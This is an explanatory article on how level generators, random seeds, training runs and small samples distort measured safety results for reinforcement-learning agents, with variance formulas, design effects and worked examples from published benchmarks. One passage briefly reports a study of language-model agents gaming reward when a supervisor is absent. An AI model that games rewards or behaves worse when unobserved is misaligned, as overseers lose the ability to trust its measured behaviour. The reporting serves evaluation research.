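# How level generation, random seeds and small samples distort safety results for AI agents

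## Generated test levels and the safety claims that rest on them

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. To find out whether an agent behaves safely, researchers usually put it into simulated situations and count how often it does something harmful. In many of these tests, a program uses random numbers to generate the situations, such as mazes, room layouts or traffic scenes. The researchers then publish a failure rate, or conclude that one training method gives safer agents than another. These results depend partly on luck, because using other mazes or training the same agent again would have given a different number, and sometimes the opposite conclusion.

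Most agents in this literature learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent starts as a neural network with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside it). At each step the network receives an observation and assigns a probability to every possible action. This rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. The agent draws an action from those probabilities, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that its designers set high when the task goes well. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Safety plays no part in this process unless the designers include it. In the studies below, training lasts between 200,000 and 500 million steps, after which the weights stay fixed. A training run is one complete pass from random weights to a finished policy, and an episode is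 one attempt by the finished agent.

### From a seed to a maze

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) presents Procgen, a benchmark of 16 generated video-game-like environments built to test how well agents cope with situations they have not met before. Procgen measures reward, not safety. One of its games is a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese. The maze program picks a size between 3×3 and 25×25 and starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells. It then goes through the walls in random order and removes a wall if the cells on its two sides are not yet connected. This leaves exactly one route between any two cells.

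A level generator is a program that builds levels from random-looking numbers. A formula computes these numbers from a starting number, the level seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Seed 7 therefore always produces the same maze, while seed 8 may produce a very different one. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that in most benchmarks of this type, a seed or similar label selects one level, meaning one concrete environment, from a large collection. Bamford, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *GriddlyJS*, describe generators as programs that specify probability distributions, which set how likely each level is. This property matters most for testing. Whoever wrote the maze program, for example, decided, perhaps without much thought, that tiny mazes should come up as often as huge ones.

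Procgen accepts only a seed, so the experimenter can neither control nor observe what the generator varies, as *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) points out. Someone who wants mazes with the cheese at the end of a long dead end has to generate many mazes and search for ones that fit. Different seeds can also produce identical levels, especially when the levels are small. In Cobbe and colleagues' protocol, an agent trains on a fixed set of 200 easy or 500 hard levels and is tested on the full distribution, nearly all of which it has never seen. Levels from the same generator that were not used in training are called held-out levels.

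Suppose a researcher adds a mousetrap to each maze (Procgen has none) and reports that the mouse stepped on it in 10% of episodes. Chance affected that figure in three ways. The generator drew the test mazes at random, and some have the trap in the only corridor to the cheese. Training was also partly random. Finally, the mouse draws its actions from probabilities, so it can hit the trap on one attempt and miss it on the next, in the same maze with the same weights.

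Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used separate seeds for maps, training and testing in a small grid world, though the study measured task success and not safety. The map seed fixes the walls and starting positions. The training seed fixes the initial weights, the order in which the agent visits the training maps, and the random draws of its actions while it learns. A third seed fixes those draws when the trained agent plays a test map. Repeating six of the training runs with the same training seeds reproduced the final weights bit for bit. Reveron-Fonseca also compared the layouts and removed duplicates, so that no test map was identical to a training map generated from a different seed.

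### What the tests count as unsafe

The simplest safety score is the failure rate, the share of episodes that end in a defined catastrophe, such as the mouse getting caught in the trap. It gives every failure the same weight and doesn't count near misses.

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, keeps a running tally instead. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box in a space full of things it should not touch, among them fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode. By default each time step with an unsafe contact counts 1 towards a cost, separate from the reward. The problem that Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set for the agent is to

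maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where r is the reward and c the cost at each step, E stands for the average over episodes, and d is a limit that a person chooses. Researchers still work this way. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a much faster benchmark in the same line, call a policy safe when its cost per episode, averaged over 128 episodes, stays below 25. An average can hide a good deal. A robot that runs up a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten, and none in the other nine, averages 20 and passes.

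SafeLife measures damage that its reward deliberately leaves out. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) generates levels in which cells on a grid live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and the agent earns points for creating patterns in some places or clearing them from others. Neutral green patterns often stand in the way, and the agent loses no points for destroying them. To measure side effects, the software runs a copy of the level without the agent acting, for as many steps as the episode lasted. It then follows both versions for 1,000 more states, averages each into a map of how often each type of cell occupies each square, and computes how much material would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. An agent that leaves the green patterns alone scores zero. Where patterns grow at random, the minimum score is about 0.1, because even two undisturbed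 runs differ by that much.

An agent can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. If a mouse is trained only in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, "find the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" earn the same reward, and the mouse may learn either. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization if the mouse learns to go to the corner. This failure can be detected only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, which are called distinguishing levels. The natural score is the share of these levels in which the mouse heads for the empty corner.

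A related method is to keep a score that the agent never receives. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, gave each of their small environments a hidden performance function, which in some environments differs from the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents built on language models in the same environments. In one environment, where a supervisor is sometimes absent, the agents averaged 25.8 points of visible reward but only 12.3 on the hidden score.

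These scores do not convert into one another. A robot with a low average cost may have a high failure rate, and neither number measures side effects. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the field, found that only 38% of benchmarks tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, and that the lack of standard metrics makes studies hard to compare.

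### Standard error and confidence interval

Suppose one trained mouse plays 100 held-out mazes, once each, and steps on the trap in 10 of them. The estimated failure rate is 10%. Another 100 mazes might have given 7% or 14%, and the standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate that comes from sampling alone. For a share p out of n independent episodes it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/100) = 0.03,

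or 3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% confidence interval, here from about 4% to 16%. The 95% describes the procedure: if many researchers repeated the experiment with fresh mazes and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. (The approximation becomes poor when failures are very few, and with none at all it gives an interval of zero width.) Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many mazes.

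For scores other than yes or no, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual confidence interval, mean ± t × s/√n. Here n is the number of results, s is their standard deviation, which measures their spread, and s/√n is the standard error of the mean. The multiplier t is larger for small samples because they estimate the spread less reliably. For a 95% interval, t is about 1.96 for a thousand results, 2.26 for ten and 4.30 for three.

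That multiplier matters when the researcher trains several mice. If three mice from three training runs have failure rates of 6%, 10% and 14%, the average is again 10%, but n is now 3 and s is 4 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 0% to 20%. It differs from the narrower interval around 10% because it estimates the average failure rate of mice produced by this training method, rather than the failure rate of a single mouse.

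### What a result is meant to hold for

Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to one rat in a laboratory maze, and a training algorithm with all its settings fixed to the rat's subspecies. Watching one animal is not enough to describe a subspecies, yet safety papers readily move from "the agent avoided the trap" to "the method prevents accidents". This changes what the result is meant to hold for. To support a broader claim, an experiment must vary something that could stay fixed for a narrower one.

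| Target of the claim | What the researcher has to sample |
| --- | --- |
| This agent on these 100 levels | Repeated episodes on those levels |
| This agent on all levels the generator can make | Fresh levels as well |
| Agents from this training method, on this generator | Several training runs as well |
| This training method makes agents safe | Other generators, tasks and kinds of harm as well |

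*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates the first two targets for language models, which are accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population.

One table in Wainwright and Eckersley's paper supports a narrow claim, that an agent trained with a side-effect penalty did less damage on a fixed set of levels than an agent trained without one. They trained agents to create patterns in levels where nothing else moves, some with no safety incentive and some with a penalty for every cell that departed from its starting state. They trained one agent per setting and ran it ten times on each of 100 fixed levels. Without the penalty, the side-effect score averaged 0.35. With a penalty of 1, it averaged 0.21,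 and the share of the task completed fell from 0.48 to 0.42.

The difference between the two agents holds for the generator as a whole, provided nobody hand-picked the 100 levels. The table gives a spread of 0.23 for one agent and 0.21 for the other. These are standard deviations, not standard errors. Even if ten plays of a level carry no more information than one, the standard errors are only about 0.02, far smaller than the gap of 0.14 between the agents.

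The claim about the penalty as a method, however, has no confidence interval, because there is only one training run per setting. The formula for s divides by n − 1, which is zero when n is 1, so s is undefined. Playing the levels ten thousand more times would not change this, because n counts training runs. Retraining might barely change the scores, but the table cannot establish that.

The same table is evidence against the broadest claim, that such penalties make agents safe. In levels where new patterns keep growing, agents tasked with clearing patterns had their score for disturbing the randomly growing ones rise from 0.09 to 0.91 when they trained with a penalty of 0.5. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the penalty rewards an agent for destroying new growth, because this brings the board back towards its starting state.

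### Four errors

Here, a result is distorted if it has the wrong direction or size, is stated with too much confidence, or is applied too broadly.

A result has the wrong direction when the agent or method that looks safer is actually more dangerous. Ordinary chance can cause this. If one mouse steps on the trap in 10% of all mazes and another in 15%, and each is tested once on each of its own 50 random mazes, the safer mouse will fail more often than the other in about 18% of such experiments.

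Wrong estimates are often overconfident too. Patterson and colleagues show this with a standard learning algorithm called DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, where roughly one training run in twenty goes very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of the bad ones is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A researcher with ten such runs overestimates the average and, because the scores are similar, underestimates the spread, which produces a narrow interval around a wrong number. In their example, four of the intervals they computed missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough to reveal the spread, and 30 to estimate the average. They were measuring reward, where one bad run in twenty is a nuisance, but in a safety test that run may be what the researcher is looking for.

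A paper can report an accurate estimate and a valid interval for one agent on one generator, yet claim too much by announcing a safe training method in its abstract. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what connects a benchmark score to the conclusions people draw from it, starts from the premise that stronger claims need more evidence. For a claim about a training method, the additional evidence must be of a different kind, because testing the same agent on another thousand mazes narrows the interval for that agent but adds nothing about agents that nobody has trained yet.

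## How levels, training runs and repeated episodes each add uncertainty

Suppose a researcher trains five mice with the same method and runs each mouse ten times in each of the same 100 mazes. A mouse steps on the trap in 500 of the 5,000 episodes, a failure rate of 10%. The standard error formula for independent episodes doesn't apply to this rate, because episodes that share a mouse or a maze tend to end the same way. One mouse that often steps on the trap affects 1,000 results, and one maze with the trap in its only corridor affects 50.

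The remedy is to split the variance by source and divide each part by the number of times the experiment sampled that source. Reveron-Fonseca does this for agents in generated maps, using a method from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics long used in exam scoring.

### Deriving the formula

Let K be the number of training runs, M the number of levels, and N the number of episodes that each trained agent plays on each level. Mouse k has some true probability of failing in maze m, which is the share of episodes it would fail if it played that maze forever. This probability is a sum of four parts:

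p_km = μ + r_k + l_m + i_km.

Here μ is the average failure rate over all the mice the method could produce and all the mazes the generator could make. The run effect r_k is how much worse mouse k is than the average mouse, and the level effect l_m is how much more dangerous maze m is than the average maze. The run-by-level effect i_km is the remaining difference. For example, a mouse may be careful in general but bad at one kind of corner. A single episode ends in failure (1) or not (0), so its outcome also differs from p_km by a random amount.

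The reported failure rate averages all these parts, over K run effects, M level effects, KM run-by-level effects and KMN episodes. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is convenient here because the variances of independent quantities add up, while dividing a quantity by K divides its variance by K². The sum of K independent run effects has variance K × V_run, so their average has variance K × V_run/K² = V_run/K. The same argument works for the other parts and gives

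variance of the failure rate = V_run/K + V_level/M + V_run×level/(KM) + V_episode/(KMN).

The standard error is the square root of this.

V_run measures how much the trained agents differ in their average failure rate, and only more training runs reduce its contribution. V_level measures how much levels differ in their average danger across agents, and only more levels reduce its contribution. V_run×level measures how much the relative danger of levels varies from agent to agent. It usually matters less because it is averaged over all KM combinations of K runs and M levels. V_episode measures how much results vary when the same agent repeats the same level. Playing each level more often reduces only this part.

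For yes-or-no outcomes, the four variances add up to μ(1 − μ), the same total used in the simple formula for a share. The simple formula is wrong because it divides all of that total by KMN.

### A worked example

If the standard deviations are 0.05 between runs, 0.15 between levels and 0.10 for the run-by-level effect, their variances add up to 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.035. At a failure rate of 10%, the total variance of a single episode's pass-or-fail result is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so the remaining 0.055 comes from variation between repeated episodes of the same run on the same level.

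| Source | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | 0.0025 | 5 | 0.000500 |
| Levels | 0.0225 | 100 | 0.000225 |
| Run-by-level effect | 0.0100 | 500 | 0.000020 |
| Episodes | 0.0550 | 5,000 | 0.000011 |
| Total | 0.0900 | | 0.000756 |

The standard error is √0.000756, or about 0.027. Wrongly treating all 5,000 episodes as independent gives √(0.09/5,000), or about 0.004. With a multiplier of 1.96, the correct 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%, while the wrong one runs from 9.2% to 10.8%. The 5,000 episodes provide as much information about the method as 119 episodes, each with a newly trained mouse in a new maze.

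Variation between episodes is the largest source of variance in a single result but adds the least to the final error. Playing every maze 100 times instead of ten, for 50,000 episodes in all, leaves the standard error at 0.027. Doubling the number of mazes lowers it to 0.025, and doubling the number of mice lowers it to 0.022. With the original 5,000 episodes, the researcher can lower it to 0.023 by having each mouse play 1,000 mazes once instead of 100 mazes ten times. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, make the same point about agents built on language models. If tasks differ five times as much as repeated attempts at one task, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. Writing new tasks by hand is expensive, but a level generator makes new levels at almost no cost.

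The example's variances are invented, and real ones can be quite different. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 agents without memory to pick up a ball and tested them on 64 maps. The standard deviations were about 0.06 between runs, 0.30 between maps and 0.14 for the run-by-map effect. The variation between maps, the largest of the three, gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points on its own, so no number of training runs could have narrowed a 95% interval for new maps to ±5 points. That would have taken about 140 maps, even with unlimited training runs.

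The balance also varies between tasks. For *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents per Atari game and recorded 100 episodes from each agent. In one set, the ten agents had similarly wide ranges of scores, so chance variation in a few episodes from each could have been mistaken for a difference between agents. In Space Invaders, the combined scores had two separate peaks. They summarized the Breakout scores as 209.3 ± 3.2, which looks precise, but the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the game's first level.

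In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that turns seeds into levels, each an arrangement of doors and drawers in an IKEA shelf. Two robots in different laboratories, Spot and Stretch, then had to open them. Across the test shelves, Spot opened 88% of drawers and Stretch 64%. But Spot opened only 65% on one small subset of shelves, and Stretch opened 71% on another, so testing each robot on just that subset would have ranked them in the wrong order. More attempts on the same shelves would not have fixed this, because the variance of a robot's measured success rate cannot fall below the level variance divided by the number of shelves.

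### Which terms belong to which claim

If a claim holds a source of uncertainty fixed, the term for that source drops out. For example, if the claim is only about these 100 mazes, the random choice of mazes adds no error.

| Target of the claim | Terms that remain | Standard error in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One mouse, these 100 mazes | V_episode/(MN) | 0.007 |
| One mouse, all mazes | (V_level + V_run×level)/M + V_episode/(MN) | 0.019 |
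| The training method, these 100 mazes | V_run/K + V_run×level/(KM) + V_episode/(KMN) | 0.023 |
| The training method, all mazes | All four | 0.027 |

When a researcher makes a claim about one mouse, its clumsiness is part of what they want to measure, so the run term disappears. The researcher then adds the run-by-level variance to the level variance, since both describe how this mouse's failure rate changes from maze to maze. When a researcher compares two methods on the same mazes, much of the level term cancels.

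The table has no row for the broadest claim, that the method makes agents safe in general, because the formula has no term for differences between generators or tasks. Covering that claim would require adding a variance term for those differences, divided by the number of generators tested. Estimating that variance takes more than one generator, just as estimating V_run takes more than one training run.

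Many published error bars support a narrower claim than the one they accompany. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, one model answered the same items with three random seeds, and its scores had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on each of the five tasks. The paper warns against reading this as a confidence interval, because the items stayed the same and the choice of items is the largest source of uncertainty. Error bars can also be too wide for the claim. NIST points out that this happens when the usual formula, the standard deviation between questions divided by √n, is applied to a claim about only the benchmark's own questions.

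### Why pooled attempts look so precise

Pooling treats repeated attempts on one level as if each came from a new level. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show its effect in a simulation of one fixed agent, so the run term does not apply. They drew a success probability for each of 20 tasks uniformly between 0 and 1, then simulated 20 attempts per task. The average success rate was 0.48. Its standard error was 0.073 when the calculation accounted for the grouping of attempts by task, and 0.025 when it pooled all 400 attempts.

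The randomness of the attempts alone accounts for a standard error of 0.020. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having just 20 tasks. Even if we knew the agent's exact success probability on each task, the standard error would still be about 0.07.

The pooled standard error is √(s²/(MN)), where s² is the variance of the individual outcomes. Adding attempts increases MN but barely changes s², which stays near 0.25 in this simulation, so the standard error keeps shrinking. It falls to about 0.011 with 100 attempts per task and would fall to about 0.0001 with a million, even though the 20 tasks are the same. The pooled figure greatly understates the uncertainty about the wider population of tasks. It slightly overstates the uncertainty about these 20 tasks because it counts differences between tasks as noise.

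Milletarì and Kundu also derive the correct figure by going through all pairs of attempts. Let v be the variance between tasks and q the variance between attempts at one task. A single outcome has variance v + q. Two attempts at the same task share its difficulty, so they have covariance v, meaning that they tend to deviate from the overall average in the same direction. Attempts at different tasks have none. Each task has N attempts and N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different attempts, so the variance of the overall average is

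M × [N(v + q) + N(N − 1)v]/(MN)² = (v + q)/(MN) × [1 + (N − 1) × v/(v + q)].

Pooling keeps only the factor (v + q)/(MN) and leaves out the bracket.

### Intraclass correlation and design effect

The fraction v/(v + q) in that bracket is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, where a cluster is a group of results with a common cause, such as all episodes on one level. It ranges from 0, where the result of one episode gives no information about the next one on the same level, to 1, where every episode on a level ends the same way and repeating it adds no information.

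With m results per cluster, the whole bracket is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, so the standard error grows by its square root. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative. In the simulation, ρ was about 0.4, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6. This made the standard error √8.6 ≈ 2.9 times as large, 0.073 instead of 0.025.

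Even a small ρ matters if the clusters are large. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers safety tests that draw their prompts from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports a result that loses significance when corrected for clustering. An agent made 360 attempts, ten on each of 36 facts, and the uncorrected effect was 1.99 standard errors from zero, just enough to count as significant. ρ was only 0.077, but that gives a design effect of 1.69 and widens the interval to between −0.03 and 0.23, which includes zero.

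As repeats are added, the effective sample size per cluster approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between repeats in the same cluster. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when language models rated the same item ten times, which made the ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

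Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with web search on the 26 hardest questions. It was correct in 6.6% of attempts, with 64 attempts per question, and the published 95% interval is 1.0% to 12.2%. Pooling the 1,664 attempts would have given an interval of roughly 5.4% to 7.8%. The paper prints both the pooled formula and the correct one, and a reader who copies the pooled formula will get intervals several times narrower than those in the paper's tables.

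This design effect accounts for only one kind of clustering. In the example with five mice, results cluster by mouse as well as by maze, so correcting for the mazes alone would still leave the standard error too small. The four-term formula accounts for both.

### Estimating the variances from a results table

*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five attempts by the model GPT-6 Astra at each of 50 computer tasks. The model got full credit every time on 42 tasks and four times out of five on two tasks, but never on the other six. If anything less than full credit counts as a failure, the model failed 12.8% of its attempts.

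For a task with failure share p over N attempts, the estimated variance between attempts is p(1 − p) × N/(N − 1). This is 0.2 for the two tasks with one failure and zero for the other 48, so the average, which is the episode variance, is 0.008. The variance between the 50 failure shares is 0.107. Some of this is chance, since even equally hard tasks would have different failure shares after five attempts. Subtracting 0.008/5 removes that part and leaves a level variance of 0.106. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.106/(0.106 + 0.008), or 0.93, and the 250 attempts give about as much information as 53 independent ones. The standard error is √(0.107/50), or 0.046, compared with 0.021 if all 250 attempts were pooled as independent.

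Leaving out the subtraction inflates ρ when there are few attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues leave it out, estimating the variance between questions directly from the question averages. On the hardest GAIA questions, their ρ for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 with two attempts to 0.30 with 64. They attribute this to regression to the mean, but leaving out the subtraction would produce a drop of about this size.

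A researcher who wants only the standard error for one agent on new levels needs only to average the attempts on each level and apply the ordinary formula to those averages. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 146 biology problems with three attempts each. The best model in the basic setup scored 38.4%, with an interval from 31.3% to 45.4%. Treating all 438 attempts as independent would have given an interval from about 34% to 43%. The ratio of the two widths implies a ρ of about 0.7, so readers can sometimes recover the correlation from a published interval.

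With several training runs, the researcher makes a table with one row per run and one column per level, and writes the failure share of the N episodes in each cell. Reveron-Fonseca's estimators then amount to this:

1. Average p(1 − p) × N/(N − 1) over all cells to get V_episode.
2. From each cell, subtract its row average and its column average and add the overall average. Square the results, sum them and divide by (K − 1)(M − 1). Call this A. V_run×level is A − V_episode/N.
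3. V_run is the variance of the row averages minus A/M.
4. V_level is the variance of the column averages minus A/K.

Substituting these into the four-term formula simplifies the squared standard error to the variance of the row averages divided by K, plus the variance of the column averages divided by M, minus A/(KM). In the example, the expected values give 0.002655/5 + 0.0256/100 − 0.0155/500 = 0.000756, as before. Using only the spread between the mice would give √(0.002655/5), or 0.023, which is the standard error for the method on these particular mazes.

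Steps 2 to 4 can give negative variance estimates because they subtract one noisy number from another. Reveron-Fonseca reports these estimates as zero, since a variance cannot be negative. Such a zero means the experiment was too small to detect the variance, which may still exist.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Five training runs give a poor estimate of V_run. If the run effects follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation between runs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With three runs, the upper limit is more than six times the estimate. Multiplying the standard error by a larger number makes up for some of this. In the example, a standard approximation raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.3, which widens the interval to between 4% and 16%. No multiplier helps if the five runs include none of the rare bad ones, as in the PuddleWorld example.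 Even 30 runs can be too few if the measure is crude. When Reveron-Fonseca scored each run only by whether the agent had "acquired" the task, the 95% interval for the run variance was 0 to 0.082.

The level term assumes that the levels are independent random draws from the distribution the claim is about. If a researcher picked the 100 mazes by hand, V_level/M does not measure how far the result might be from that of a wider population, and the result holds only for those 100 mazes. If the mazes are small variations on ten templates, they are closer to ten independent levels than to 100. Generating several sets and reporting the most flattering one also breaks the assumption, which is why Gläßer and colleagues want a central service to hand out the seeds. Milletarì and Kundu note that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

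Rare failures cause the most trouble for safety tests. Suppose one maze in 200 is dangerous, and a mouse fails there in 20% of episodes and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. A random set of 100 mazes contains no dangerous one about 61% of the time, in which case every variance estimate and the estimated standard error are zero. If the set contains exactly one, the expected estimate is 0.2%, twice the true rate, and the estimated level variance comes entirely from that maze. The true standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, more than the failure rate, so a symmetric interval would include negative failure rates.

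Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for such data. It gives each cluster its own failure probability, drawn from a flexible distribution between 0 and 1, and directly computes the chance of each possible number of failures. Putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent episodes is a rough substitute. Clustering also raises the chance of seeing no failures at all. With ten episodes in each of 100 mazes, that chance is about 64% for the mouse above, compared with 37% if its failures were independent.

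Gläßer and colleagues and NIST both offer a mixed-effects model as another option. It adds the effects on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. In NIST's comparison of 22 language models, such models gave narrower intervals for the wider population of questions than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions. With three failures in 5,000 episodes, the estimate would depend mostly on those assumptions.

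## Agents that are safe only on the levels they trained on

The variance formula covers only random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and not bias, which pushes every repetition of an experiment in the same direction. Testing an agent on its own training levels is biased and usually makes the agent look safer than it is. For example, a mouse that trains in only ten mazes can learn ten routes that happen to miss the traps without learning to avoid traps, and those routes won't help it in an eleventh maze.

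Running more episodes in the ten training mazes does not reveal the problem. The run-by-level effects from the previous section average zero over randomly drawn mazes, but most are negative in the training mazes because the learning algorithm adjusted the mouse's weights to do well there. If the effects in the training mazes average −b, the measured failure rate converges to μ − b instead of the true average μ. With μ at 10% and b at 9 percentage points, the researcher measures about 1%, and running a hundred times as many episodes only narrows the interval around 1%. Adding more mice doesn't help either if each one is tested only in the mazes it trained in.

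Held-out levels reveal when an agent is safe only on the levels it trained on. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) defines the generalisation gap as an agent's average reward on its training levels minus its average reward on held-out ones. For a failure rate or a penalty for unsafe behaviour, the gap is the held-out average minus the training average, so a positive gap means the agent is less safe on new levels.

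### How an agent memorises levels

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an agent that sees only the squares next to it and can find the goal by following blue tiles. One training maze has a shortcut, and the agent can recognise that maze from its first observation. It can therefore ignore the tiles there and still collect the full reward. In a new maze that looks the same at the start, the agent is likely to take the same turns and miss the goal.

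They also looked for this kind of recognition in real agents, trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. A linear classifier given the activity inside an agent's network could identify the level the agent was in 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% by guessing. Across games and ways of choosing the training levels, the correlation between this level information and the generalisation gap was 0.6.

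An agent can have a small gap because it performs about equally badly on training and held-out levels. This happened when Garcin and colleagues picked training levels to suppress the level information. The classifier's accuracy fell to 19% and the gap was the smallest of any strategy they tried, but the scores on held-out levels were the worst. A safety test should therefore report the failure rate on held-out levels, with the gap as an explanation of it.

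### How many levels prevent memorising

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on hand-made levels of a Zelda-like game. The player has to find a key and leave through a door without getting killed. The scores below are averages over four training runs with 30 episodes each.

| Trained on | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
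| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Level 4 only | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | 5.93 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Maximum possible | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 |

Agents that trained on one level did worse than random play in five of the eight tests on other levels. Those that trained on four levels scored high on all four but poorly on the fifth.

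Cobbe and colleagues showed that agents can look competent when they have only memorised levels. They gave the agent the same sequence of levels in every episode, instead of starting each episode on a fresh random level. The agent moved on whenever it finished a level, and the episode ended at its first failure. In most of the 16 Procgen games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the 20th. Cobbe and colleagues then tested them on random sequences and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

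In a second experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, scoring much higher on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels, which they attribute to the mix of levels acting as a curriculum. The 500 hard levels in their protocol are near the point where agents start to generalise, so anyone who follows it should expect a large gap and should not take a safety figure from the training levels.

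### Lava gridworlds and CoinRun

These experiments measured reward, but *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) measured safety by testing whether an agent that has met a danger in training can avoid it in a new place. The first levels were 5×5 grids with one lava square and one goal. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching lava. Either event ended the episode, which otherwise stopped after 50 steps. Touching lava counted as a catastrophe, and running out of time counted as an acceptable failure. In one version the agent saw the whole map, and in the other it saw only a 3×3 area and uncovered the rest by moving around.

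Kenton and colleagues trained agents with DQN, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The training sets ranged from a single level to 1,000. Agents that played almost perfectly on 1,000 training levels still walked into lava on some unseen levels. The paper gives the catastrophe rates only as curves. For unseen levels in the partly hidden version, the axis is marked up to 9%, so the worst rate was probably around 10%.

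Seeing the whole map helped agents solve more unseen levels but left the catastrophe rate about the same. An agent can evidently get better at new levels without getting safer on them, so reward curves such as Procgen's can't replace a measurement of safety.

Two modifications reduced catastrophes, even with very few training levels. One was an ensemble, which averaged the action values of nine separately trained networks so that one network's overestimate of a fatal move would rarely determine the agent's choice. The other was a blocking classifier, a separate network that learned from the training episodes which moves lead into lava. If the classifier's estimated chance of catastrophe for a move was above a threshold (50% in the paper's example), the agent had to try its next-best move, and if no move passed, the episode ended. With more than 100 training levels, however, agents with the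 classifier solved fewer unseen levels than plain DQN agents, possibly because it also blocked harmless moves.

The main evidence for both modifications is curves averaged over nine seeds per method, with no measure of spread. Each ensemble also contained nine networks, and the paper does not make clear whether the ensemble curve comes from nine ensembles or one.

Kenton and colleagues first presented only the gridworlds, at a workshop, and concluded that simple modifications can significantly reduce catastrophes. The longer version added CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin on the right. They removed every hazard except lava and limited the agent to six actions, which cut training from 256 million steps to 10 million. They trained five agents for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels) using PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

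In CoinRun, agents that played perfectly on a few training levels again failed to do so on new levels, both in reaching the coin and in avoiding lava. Ensembles of five agents gave no significant gain, whether the agents voted on each action or averaged their preferences. The ensembles fell into lava about as often as a single agent did, with a slight improvement at 10 training levels. The CoinRun results alone would make ensembles look useless, although the workshop paper's results suggested that they improve safety.

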